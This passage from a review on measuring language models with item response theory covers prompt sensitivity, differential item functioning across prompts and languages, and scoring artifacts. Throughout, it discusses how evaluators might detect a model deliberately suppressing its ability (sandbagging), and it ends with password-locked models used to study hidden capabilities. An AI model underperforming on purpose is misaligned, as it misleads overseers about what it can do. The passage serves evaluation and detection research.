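Wang and colleagues also asked who the test-takers are. If an evaluator gives one model ten personas, the result could be ten test-takers or one test-taker measured ten times. They proposed treating the personas as a population if scores differ as much between personas as they do between people, and as repeated measurements if scores differ only as much as one person's do from day to day.

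One experiment on reading-comprehension questions suggests that running one model under several prompts gives repeated measurements of one test-taker rather than results from several test-takers. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) gave models prompts that included personas of strong and weak students. On average, the strong persona scored only 0.56 percentage points above the weak one. The paper also estimated how sharply each question separates strong from weak test-takers and compared these estimates with those from human students. The correlation with the human values averaged −0.006 when the test-takers were one model under four prompts, and 0.211 when they were different models with one prompt each. Personas within one model did not produce a useful spread of ability, so a group defined by a prompt should contain many different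 models.

### PromptEval

In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues introduced PromptEval, a method for estimating a model's scores across a large set of prompt templates without running every question under every template. It analyses one language model at a time and puts the templates in the role of test-takers. The basic version is a Rasch model:

log-odds of a right answer = θᵢ − βⱼ

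Here θᵢ measures how well the language model does under template i, and βⱼ is the difficulty of question j. The evaluator runs a small sample of template-question pairs, chosen so that each template and each question appears about equally often, then uses the fitted equation to predict success on the remaining pairs. Suppose a template has been run on 10 of 100 questions, with 7 right, and the equation predicts an average success rate of 0.6 on the other 90. The template's estimated score is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.61.

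More elaborate versions describe each template by its features, such as whether it contains colons or line breaks, or by an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text. Results from one template then inform the estimates for similar templates. On MMLU, PromptEval could accurately estimate the distribution of scores across 100 templates using as much compute as two single-prompt evaluations.

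Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 95th percentile of that distribution as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve, and the 5th as what a user with no such skill might get. An evaluator worried about a hidden capability cares most about the top of the distribution. PromptEval needs the most data to estimate the extremes, whereas 200 answers per task were usually enough for the median.

PromptEval's equation has no term for the interaction between question and template. Each template shifts the log-odds of every question by the same amount, so PromptEval assumes that any suppression is uniform and cannot detect DIF between prompts. If a template made a model fail chemistry questions but did not affect its history answers, the template would receive a somewhat lower θ.

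Maia Polo and colleagues' own data suggest that this assumption is too simple. They ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. Averaged over all 57 subjects, a model's score varied relatively little between templates, but within a single subject the best and worst templates typically differed by about ten percentage points. Some of that gap is chance, since the best and worst of 100 scores would differ somewhat even if the templates were equally good. But templates that worked well in one subject often did not work well in another. The most consistent model was Gemma-7B-it, with a Kendall's W of 0.45, where 1 means the same ranking of templates in every subject and 0 means no agreement. Fitting the equation separately for each subject, as Maia Polo and colleagues do, avoids the worst of the problem but cannot show which questions a template affects.

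Prompts can also serve as items. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), a language model rates pieces of text under several prompts, and θ is the text's perceived quality. The paper leaves DIF to future work.

### What DOVE contains

Estimating how individual items react to individual prompts takes far more data than PromptEval needs. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, built a public dataset of about 250 million model answers. They took 100 random questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets, most of them subject tests from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, for a total of 7,800 questions. They then varied the prompt in five ways:

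| Dimension | Example | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the options | Roman or Arabic numerals | 6 |
| Separator between options | semicolon or vertical bar | 7 |
| Order of the options | original order, or correct answer first | 6 |
| Wording of the instruction | paraphrases | 13 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | none or five | 2 |

These values combine into 6,552 possible prompts for each question. Habba and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters), an OLMo model and Mistral-7B. They left out commercial chatbots because providers may alter prompts without saying so, and because running about 60 million prompts per model would have cost too much. Even with small open models, the project took roughly 5,000 GPU hours.

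The full crossing lets an analyst isolate one dimension. To find the effect of Greek letters as option labels, for example, the analyst averages over every separator, order, wording and number of worked examples. When Habba and colleagues did this, each of the five dimensions changed accuracy. Paraphrasing the instructions changed Mistral's accuracy by 8 percentage points. The effects also differed between models. Greek letters were the best labels for OLMo but only third best for Mistral. However, there were some questions a model got wrong under every prompt and others it always got right.

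Habba and colleagues marked each free-text answer by finding the option closest to it in meaning. A prompt that leads to unusual replies could therefore lower the score by causing correct answers to be matched to the wrong option.

### PrismEval

*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, introduces PrismEval, a model that treats each prompt configuration as a group. A configuration is one complete combination of features such as labels, separator and order. The dissertation applies PrismEval to the five open-weight models and 6,005 configurations from DOVE.

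Ordinary DIF methods cannot handle so many groups. With 100 questions, 6,005 configurations give 600,500 question-configuration pairs, each of which could have its own shift in difficulty. Prompts also differ from the usual groups in a more basic way. The dissertation argues that a prompt configuration changes both the difficulty of the task and the capability of the model at once, whereas a test does not alter fixed characteristics such as a student's sex or country.

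PrismEval deals with the number of groups by breaking each configuration down into its parts. In a simplified form, the equation is

log-odds of a right answer = θ − b + main effects + u

The main effects are the average contributions of the prompt variables, such as Greek letters or semicolons. DOVE's five dimensions have 34 values in total. With one value in each dimension as the baseline, 29 numbers describe all the main effects for a model, whereas separate estimates for the 6,005 configurations would require thousands. The last term, u, is a residual random item effect, which is what remains for one item under one configuration after accounting for the main effects.

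Suppose Greek letters lower the log-odds by 0.3 on average and semicolons lower them by 0.2. The main effects predict a drop of 0.5 when a prompt has both. If the log-odds on one question fall by 1.5 under that prompt, the remaining drop of 1.0 goes into u. This extra drop might arise because the question's options already contain semicolons, making it unclear where one option ends and the next begins.

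Calling u random means that PrismEval assumes its values come from a common distribution and estimates how widely they spread, instead of estimating each value freely. As a result, an isolated and poorly supported value shrinks toward zero. The dissertation fits the model by expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the hidden quantities from the current parameters and updating the parameters from those estimates. The exact distribution of the hidden quantities would be very hard to compute, so a Gaussian variational approximation replaces it with a bell curve. Regularization adds a penalty on the parameters to discourage the model from fitting noise.

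The same dissertation develops a separate method for human tests with many groups, the Group Exponential Lasso. An ordinary lasso treats each combination of item and group separately. The new penalty treats an item's group effects together, so evidence of DIF in some groups makes it easier to detect a small effect in another. In simulations, it recovered small effects that the ordinary lasso missed.

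Applied to DOVE, PrismEval showed that scores depend strongly on the prompt and that some models are systematically more sensitive than others, which Habba and colleagues had already found without a psychometric model. It also showed, for the first time, that only a small set of tasks had difficulty shifts of their own, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. This finding is a good argument for the approach because it gives benchmark designers a short list of tasks to repair. The finding also suggests that format changes act mostly through effects that many items share. If suppression by a persona worked the same way, the item-specific part of the model would capture little of it, and most of the evidence would be in the main effects.

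PrismEval needs many prompts. In simulations, it recovered the true parameters accurately when it had enough configurations. With only five language models, the thousands of configurations have to make up for the shortage of test-takers. An evaluator with three prompts, as in the economics experiment with Llama-3-8B, could not estimate a distribution of prompt effects. Persona could be a sixth dimension, crossed with the other five. Four personas would quadruple the number of prompts, although an evaluator could choose to run only a sample of them.

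### Languages as groups

The closest large demonstration of DIF between contexts compares languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard gave translated versions of the same questions to more than 100 instruction-tuned models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They tested 102 models in 11 languages on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school mathematics problems, and 103 models in seven languages on a 400-question version of Global MMLU. Each language is a group, and the same models are the test-takers in every group.

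Dhar and colleagues first fitted a separate Rasch model for each language to estimate how difficult each question was in that language. They then ranked the questions by difficulty within each language and measured how much each question's rank varied across languages. On MGSM, the standard deviation of a question's rank ranged from 2.8 places for the most stable question to 91.8 for the least stable. They used the most stable quarter of the questions as anchors, which came to 63 of the 250 on MGSM.

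English served as the reference group. For every other language, Dhar and colleagues used the anchors to put its question difficulties on the English scale. They then tested whether each remaining question was harder or easier than in English, using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
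| Lowest and highest language | 34% and 63% | 21% and 69% |
| Average size of the shift, in log-odds | 1.14 | 1.50 |

These shifts are very large by the standards of human testing. A shift of 1.14 in log-odds is about 2.7 on the ETS scale, where large DIF begins at 1.5, and only about 1% of the American school-test items in Maeda and Lu's analysis exceeded that cut-off. The average includes some estimation error because Dhar and colleagues ignored the direction of each shift, so random errors do not cancel. Swahili had the highest rate of DIF on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest rate on MGSM.

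Dhar and colleagues found that science and medical questions kept their order of difficulty across languages better than questions in other subjects, and they conclude that reasoning questions hold up better in translation than culturally specific ones. Yet their DIF analysis flagged 45.1% of the questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and only 23.5% in the humanities. Both results can be true if the science questions differ more widely in difficulty, because large shifts in difficulty between languages would then change their order less. A benchmark can therefore pass a check on rank order and still contain many questions with DIF.

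The DIF test covered only difficulty. Dhar and colleagues could not find anchors for discriminations because these agreed so poorly between languages. On MGSM, the correlation between two languages' discriminations averaged 0.10. When the researchers split the models into two halves and estimated discriminations from each half in the same language, the two sets correlated at 0.61, so small samples do not explain the poor agreement between languages. Metric invariance requires equal discriminations, so invariance between languages already fails at the metric level.

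A persona changes only the text around a question, but translation changes the question itself, and a poor translation can make it ambiguous or wrong in one language for every model. The DIF rates between languages are therefore a poor guide to how much DIF a persona or a mention of testing would cause. The study does show that about 100 models are enough for an item-by-item DIF analysis between contexts.

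### What the anchors can hide

Dhar and colleagues chose the anchors from the same answers they later used to test for DIF. They set aside the most stable quarter of the questions as anchors, so the 48.3% rate covers only the less stable questions, or about 90 of the 187 tested on MGSM. If none of the 63 anchors has DIF, the rate for all 250 questions is about 36%. The p-values also don't account for the selection, an objection that Chen and colleagues raise against purification in human testing.

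A question's difficulty can change even when its rank does not. Questions at the extremes tend to lie further apart on the difficulty scale than those in the middle, so a very hard question can become much harder or easier without changing rank. Some anchors may have stable ranks only because of this spacing.

For research on suppression, the more serious limit is that equating removes any drop common to all the items. Suppose every language has its own Rasch fit with the models' average ability set to zero, so that lower scores in Swahili show up as higher difficulties:

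| | Difficulty in English | Difficulty in Swahili | Raw shift | Shift after equating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors (average) | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Question A | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Question B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Question C | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Equating subtracts the anchors' average shift of 1.5 from every question. Question C then shows no DIF, although the models do much worse on it in Swahili. Question B even appears easier in Swahili, because it became harder by less than the anchors did. If every question on the test behaved like question C, the analysis would detect no DIF, even though a model with a 50% chance of success would drop to 18%.

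This suits Dhar and colleagues, who want to know which questions change by more than the overall effect of language. They note in an appendix that matching models on ability is "ill-defined" here, because language affects overall performance. An evaluator looking for suppression, however, wants to know the quantity that equating subtracts. The 1.5 still appears as the estimated difference between the groups, but the DIF test does not examine it.

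The study of model families mentioned above has a similar limitation. It constrains the family effects on each item to sum to zero, so each effect is a deviation from the item's average across families. It also adjusts for each model's overall capability before estimating these effects, and that adjustment would absorb a drop in one family's performance on every item.

### Assigning the effect to ability

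An analyst can instead hold each item's difficulty equal across contexts and let the model's ability vary. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Masked Advantage* for roughly 80 models and 13 languages other than English, to ask whether models know more about a culture than their scores in its language suggest.

One study tested models on two sets of questions, one that needs no local knowledge and one about matters specific to a region. Each model answered both sets in English and in the local language, and a shared Rasch model estimated a separate ability for each combination of set and language. For Telugu and Nepali, average ability was 1.22 lower in the local language than in English on the general questions, but only 0.27 lower on the local questions. The difference, 0.95, is the advantage of the local language for local knowledge after adjusting for the models' weaker command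 of that language. This adjusted advantage was positive in 98% of the model-language combinations in the main results, including many where the model scored higher in English on the local questions.

A DIF analysis could produce the same numbers. With the general questions as anchors, the drop of 1.22 would become the difference between the groups, and the local questions would show DIF of 0.95 in favour of the local language. But Zhang and colleagues chose their comparison questions for a reason that did not depend on the answers: questions without local content should not benefit from the local language. An evaluator who suspects that a prompt suppresses knowledge of chemical weapons could similarly use general arithmetic as the comparison. This would reveal selective suppression, but not a prompt that lowered performance on both sets equally.

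The results depend on translation. Zhang and colleagues assume that a question is equally difficult in every language, but Dhar and colleagues found significant shifts in difficulty in almost a third of the items they tested on Global MMLU, the source of the general questions. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel in an average over many questions, but a consistent bias would remain. The general questions were translated from English, and the local ones were translated into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers local-language scores on the general set and English scores on the local set, and both effects increase the apparent advantage. Native speakers checked the translations of the local questions and kept only the good ones, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out.

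### Personas and deliberate suppression

None of these studies tests whether a persona or an instruction to underperform changes how ability items function. DOVE varies formatting, instruction wording and worked examples, and the cross-language studies vary the language. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* runs a DIF analysis across personas, using four commercial models that answered a depression questionnaire as people from different demographic groups. It found DIF by gender, in patterns that differed from those in human data. The questionnaire has no right answers, so the result concerns how models portray people and can't show whether a persona reduces their ability.

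Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to sandbag, in some cases through a persona, but they used a benchmark of refusals. They looked for implausible answer patterns and shifts in estimated ability, but did not test whether item parameters differed between contexts. A direct test would be to give many models the same ability items under a plain prompt and one that suppresses performance, with anchor items chosen before anyone saw the answers.

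## The case that prompt sensitivity comes mostly from scoring

Every method described so far assumes that the marks it analyzes are correct. Software usually marks language models' answers, and it can reject a right answer because of its form. If it does this more often under one prompt than another, the score drops even though the model answered just as well. An analyst who looked for DIF in those marks would mistake a fault in the software for a property of the model or the questions. On this view, evaluators should repair the scoring before they model ability, and doing so will remove much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts.

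An evaluator who has kept the model's written replies can also test this idea by re-marking them with a better scorer, without running the model again.

### How a scorer can produce a false drop

Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and counts the most probable option as the answer, without having the model write a reply. This works if the model's reply would have begun with the option. But one of the prompts in *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction puts nearly all its probability on the word "I". Suppose it gives "I" 98%, the letter B 0.9% and the letter C 0.6%. A scorer that compares only the letters would record B, even if the model would have gone on to write that it had chosen option C.

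In rigid matching, the model writes a reply, and software searches it for a fixed pattern such as "Answer: C". The search finds nothing in "I'd go with the third option". For short free-text answers, a common alternative is to count the words the reply shares with the stored answer. In an example from Hua and colleagues, "Fifty years" earns only half credit when the stored answer is "50 years".

When a scorer misses some correct answers, the measured log-odds of success fall most on the easiest items. Suppose that under a new prompt the scorer misses one correct answer in five. An item that the model answers correctly 95% of the time then scores 76%, a fall of 1.79 in log-odds, while an item at 50% scores 40%, a fall of only 0.41. A DIF analysis would therefore tend to flag the easiest items, and an evaluator might suspect the model of failing them on purpose. The scorer in effect caps the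 chance of a correct mark at 80%, and none of the three standard IRT models allows for such a cap.

### The 76-point spread and "Flaw or Artifact?"

The best-known figure for prompt sensitivity comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only the formatting of prompts that included worked examples, and LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. That was the largest difference they found, not a typical one. The sensitivity persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning. A format's performance on one model correlated only weakly with its performance on another, so a comparison of two models could depend on which format the evaluator picked.

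Hua and colleagues studied how much of this kind of sensitivity comes from the scorer. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates that differed in wording, in option labels or in how they asked for the answer.

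They then scored the models in two ways. The conventional scorers were log-likelihood for the three multiple-choice benchmarks, word overlap for questions about stories, and a mathematical parser for MATH, a set of competition problems. The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, had none. For the second method, they gave a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the stored answer and the written reply, and asked whether the reply matched the stored answer.

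On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points. With the judge, the average score was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The best template under log-likelihood scoring had come close to what the model could do, and the others had understated it.

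Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Spearman's correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship:

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Conventional scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

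On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the four open models still changed rank often. Adding the three commercial models raises the judge's figure there to 0.90, probably because they are far enough ahead of the open models that their ranks are stable.

On MATH, the conventional parser simplifies expressions and checks whether two of them are mathematically equal, and it was as stable as the judge. Stability therefore seems to depend on careful marking, whether or not a language model does it. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, however, switching from log-likelihood scoring to the judge also meant scoring written replies, so some of the improvement may come from letting the model write.

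Hua and colleagues also tested whether newer models were simply less sensitive to prompts. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, a smaller relative of the model behind the 76-point figure, scoring with the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Scoring could therefore explain much of the spread in models of that generation, although Hua and colleagues did not rerun the formats that Sclar and colleagues used.

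### Sensitivity that remains after better scoring

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark 600 answers for each benchmark, from one model answering 50 questions under all 12 templates. The students and the judge agreed closely on every benchmark except the story questions, where the students also agreed less with each other. But by the students' marks, the model answered 27% of the questions across all six benchmarks correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA, the figure was 48%.

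Hua and colleagues take these results as evidence that templates hardly matter. That is fair for average scores, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancel. The results are less reassuring for DIF analysis, which works item by item. Some of the changes on GPQA probably come from a small model guessing on questions beyond its ability.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tests reworded questions while keeping the instructions and answer format the same. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, and 34 models answered them. On MMLU, 28 of the models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about the same and one did better. The models' ranking hardly changed on any of the six benchmarks (Kendall's τ was above 0.9). Lunardi and colleagues took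 the most probable next token as the answer, so the objection to log-likelihood scoring applies. But faulty scoring is a less natural explanation for these differences when the answer format stays the same.

They suggest instead that models had seen the original questions in training. In that case, the original scores were too high and the scores on the paraphrases were closer to the truth, which is the reverse of suppression. Paraphrasing did tend to lower scores more on older benchmarks, as this explanation predicts, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant.

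### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence against the scoring view in *Brittlebench*. They altered prompts for six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways: changing words (adding typos or extra spaces, or dropping small words), padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, adding text such as an emotional appeal or a persona, and paraphrasing. They tested six open models and two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A judge model checked 2,400 prompts with the riskiest word changes and found only five that had lost information needed to answer.

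Their analysis splits the variance of the marks into two parts:

variance of marks = variance between items + average variance within items

The variance between questions is large when the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong, which reflects their difficulty. The variance within questions is large when the model gets the same question right under some prompts and wrong under others. Suppose a model gets two questions right under every prompt, a third right under half of them and a fourth right under none. The total variance is 0.234. The third question has a variance of 0.25 and the others have none, so the average variance within questions is 0.0625, or 27% of the total.

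Prompts accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so any randomness in the answers counts as an effect of the prompt. The shares also don't show whether changing the prompt raises or lowers the score. If a change of prompt makes as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, the share can be high even though the score stays the same.

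The drops in accuracy are easier to relate to suppression. For each kind of change, this table gives the percentage points lost under the most damaging version, averaged over the six benchmarks:

| Model | Changed words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
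| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Of these changes, padding is the most similar to the formatting changes of 2023, and it lowers the commercial models' scores very little. Typos and stray spaces still lower them by several points. The typo setting is severe, though, with each word having a 50% chance of being altered. People might also do worse on questions with that many typos, so part of the drop may occur because the typos make the questions harder, not because they superficially change the form.

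Brittlebench has scoring problems of its own. Models had to put their answer inside a special tag, and the software ignored anything outside it. When prompts included worked examples, padding with quotation marks cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 33% to 10.7%. A model that had only lost ability should not score far below the roughly 20 to 25% expected from random guessing on these benchmarks, so the most likely explanation is that many replies had no usable tag. The large drops for small models in the table may have the same cause.

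This objection mostly does not apply to one of Romanou and colleagues' analyses. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on prompts with typos, missing small words and extra spaces. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. Missing answers cannot explain these drops, because the analysis excluded every question for which the software could not extract an answer.

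On programming tasks, it is not always clear whether a low score reflects the scoring or the model's ability. On HumanEval, which runs a model's code against tests, altering words in the prompts cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the prompt's odd spacing into its code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The logic is right, but the program doesn't run. Whether failing this code is a scoring error depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure reasoning about programs or the ability to write working ones.

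### Items lost and items gained

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model from the start and still found a great deal of prompt sensitivity, which is evidence against the view that judge models remove most of it. The study took 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had one language model reword them in many ways. A second model discarded rewordings that changed the answer, leaving about 20 per problem. Eight open models then answered the original and every rewording, and another model judged their answers.

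Thakur and colleagues count a problem as lost if the model solved the original but failed at least one rewording, and as gained if it failed the original but solved at least one. Three of their 24 combinations of model and benchmark show the range:

| Model and benchmark | Score on original | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 93.4% | 55.2% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 62.2% | 45.8% | 30.4% |
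| Mistral-7B, MATH-Hard | 9.0% | 9.0% | 37.6% |

On average, models lost 45.9% of problems and gained 28.8%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that strong models depend most on a problem's particular wording, because losses exceed gains by more as the original score rises. Much of that pattern is arithmetic. Phi-4, for example, solved 93.4% of the original problems, so it could lose up to 93.4% but gain at most 6.6%.

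A problem also counts as lost after a single failure in about 20 attempts. If a model had a 3% chance of failing each of 20 rewordings, independently, it would lose 46% of the problems it could solve, while its average score on them would fall by only three points. Rates for individual rewordings are more informative. Adding white space made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, and splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. The white-space figure gives a rough idea of how often answers change for almost no reason.

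Some of the more damaging rewordings may have changed the problem. In the paper's main example, Phi-4 has to add up the thicknesses of four books and replies that it has too little information. The rewording, shortened in the paper, contains questions about the books but none of their measurements. If the full version also left them out, Phi-4 was right and the model that checked the rewordings was wrong. This example belongs to the type with the 48.9% loss rate.

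Thakur and colleagues reran the experiment with other models as writer, checker and judge. The average loss fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%, so the choice of these models accounts for up to 12 percentage points. The ranking of the tested models by fragility barely changed. No person checked the rewordings or the marks.

Even so, *The Wording Effect* weakens the claim that rigid scoring is the main cause, because its judge accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer. It also casts doubt on some of Brittlebench's numbers. Llama-3.1-8B solved 82.6% of the original GSM8K problems in *The Wording Effect*, whereas Brittlebench gives the much larger Llama-3.3-70B a GSM8K baseline of 53.8%. Thakur and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, which probably explains part of the gap. But the larger model, from the same developer, should not score nearly 30 points lower, and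 a mismatch between its replies and Brittlebench's scorer is a plausible reason.

Separating losses from gains is also useful outside this dispute, because it can help distinguish suppressed ability from random changes in answers. Random changes produce both losses and gains, whereas a context that suppresses ability should produce many losses and few gains on problems of medium difficulty, where performance can either rise or fall.

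### Context effects from the judge

Replacing a parser with a judge model could simply move the sensitivity from one model to another. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how far a judge's verdict depends on the wording of its own instructions. They gave 25 judges a total of 880 items across four tasks. Each judge saw an item under one instruction, under the same instruction again, and under a reworded instruction. The quantity of interest is

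cost of rewording = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings

Subtracting in this way keeps a judge's ordinary inconsistency from counting as sensitivity to wording. The loss from rewording averaged 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true. It was 4.5 and 3.4 points on two tasks in which judges picked the better of two texts, and Bellibatlu and colleagues could not show that either loss exceeded their two-point threshold for a meaningful effect.

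These judges had no known answer to check replies against. Judging is much easier with one, and Hua and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave nearly identical average scores on ARC-Challenge. An evaluator can also keep the judge's instructions fixed throughout an experiment, so their wording cannot by itself create a difference between contexts.

The reply does differ between contexts. A model playing a struggling student may write "maybe C, but I'm not sure", and a judge may be less willing to accept that than a confident "C". If the judge accepted every right answer under the plain prompt but only 97% of them under the student prompt, a model with a true score of 80% would appear to lose 2.4 points. Thakur and colleagues list a related risk among their limitations, that a judge might be more lenient towards answers to rewordings than towards answers to the original.

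For multiple-choice questions, this risk looks small, because the judge agreed almost perfectly with people in Hua and colleagues' check. For free-text answers, overall agreement is not enough, because a judge can be accurate on average and still be stricter in one context. The evaluator should have people mark a sample of replies from each context, without knowing which context a reply came from, and compare the judge's error rates across contexts.

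### What averaging over prompts can hide

Averaging over many prompts, which PromptEval makes practical, is the other common remedy. It works badly when one of the prompts is the context suspected of lowering the score. If a model scores 80% under 11 prompts and 50% under a twelfth that mentions a safety test, its average is 77.5%. With 99 ordinary prompts instead of 11, the average is 79.7%, so the 30-point drop lowers it by only 0.3 points.

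The spread across prompts is only a little more helpful. The standard deviation is 8.3 points in the first case, which would attract attention, but 3.0 points in the second, which could just as well come from small differences among all 100 prompts. An evaluator therefore has to look at the lowest scores individually and check whether they recur.

A better design varies format and context independently, as Schwager and colleagues did with wording and personas. The evaluator writes the plain prompt in 12 formats, adds a mention of a safety test to each, and compares the average scores with and without it. If scores drop in only one or two formats, a mismatch with the scorer is a more likely cause than suppression.

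Hua and colleagues' stable scores are not direct evidence about such a drop, because none of their templates gave a model a reason to do badly. Their prompts for the story questions varied widely in tone, though, from a game show to a courtroom deposition. The case for scoring is therefore strongest for ordinary changes in format and wording, and weakest when a model is asked to perform poorly or told that a good result will have consequences.

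### Checks before calling a drop suppression

The simplest safeguard is to sort replies into more categories than right and wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions under each of two prompts:

| Reply | Plain prompt | Changed context |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 600 |
| Wrong | 280 | 250 |
| Refused | 0 | 50 |
| Cut off by the length limit | 5 | 40 |
| No answer found | 15 | 60 |

The score falls from 70% under the plain prompt to 60% in the changed context. Among replies that contain an answer, however, accuracy falls only from 71.4% to 70.6%, so nearly the whole drop comes from missing answers. The questions answered may differ between the two prompts, for instance if the model refused mostly hard ones, so it's safer to compare only questions with an extractable answer under both.

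In each context, a person or a second scorer should read at least a sample of the replies in which the software found no answer. This requires written replies, which log-likelihood scoring does not produce.

Refusals need their own category because a refusal may come from a safety rule that the new context triggered, or it may be a way of withholding ability. The evaluator should therefore neither count it as ignorance nor discard it. Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded refusals separately from malformed output, and on one task Claude Sonnet's rates were 24.7% for refusals and 22.4% for malformed output. A single error rate would have combined these two problems, which have different remedies.

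Truncation can lower scores when a context makes replies longer. A model that reasons at length may reach the token limit before it names an option, and a parser may then take a letter from the unfinished reasoning as the answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave every judge the same limit of 1,024 tokens for this reason. Reasoning models may need far more, and Romanou and colleagues allowed 32,768. If raising the limit removes the drop in score, the model had not lost the ability to answer.

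To measure how much results vary by chance, the evaluator runs the plain prompt at least twice and counts the questions whose mark changes. If 8% change between two identical runs and 10% change between the plain prompt and the new context, most of the changes in the new context are noise. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token, reduces this noise, but the computers that serve the model can still introduce some.

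Prompt rankings also vary by chance with the choice of questions. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, compared 20 prompts on five random samples of 200 MMLU questions. For Mistral-7B, a different prompt came first in each sample. A context that scores worst on one sample may therefore get an ordinary score on the next, so an evaluator who chose it for its low score should retest it on new questions.

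## The case for drawing out hidden ability directly

A model may be able to do more than its answers show, even when those answers are scored accurately. If a strong model answers every question just as a weaker one would, no analysis of the answers can tell the two apart. On this view, evaluators should change the model or its prompt and see whether performance rises.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well under the prompt it is given, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would lead it to do the task well. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, it can tell a model to translate French words like a professional, but it can't include a French-English dictionary.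 One reasonable prompt that works is enough to show that a model possesses a capability, but to show that it doesn't, an evaluator would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of. Guessing aside, a test score is therefore only a lower bound on a model's ability.

### Password-locked models

To find out how well an intervention works, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. Examples with a password in the prompt had strong answers, while those without it had answers from a much weaker model. The resulting "password-locked" model does well with the password and poorly without it.

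The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password. A natural measure of success is

share of gap recovered = (score after intervention − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked and 90% with the password, an intervention that raises its score to 70% recovers 75% of the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on generating code, solving competition mathematics problems, critiquing faulty code and answering MMLU questions. The strong models had 7 billion parameters. Each task had about 3,700 to 15,400 problems, split into separate sets for locking, unlocking and testing.

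### Prompting

The simplest intervention changes only the input. An evaluator can add worked examples with correct answers, ask for careful reasoning, or begin the model's reply with words that commit it to answering correctly (prefilling). If an instruction or an unhelpful role is suppressing the ability, these additions may counteract it.

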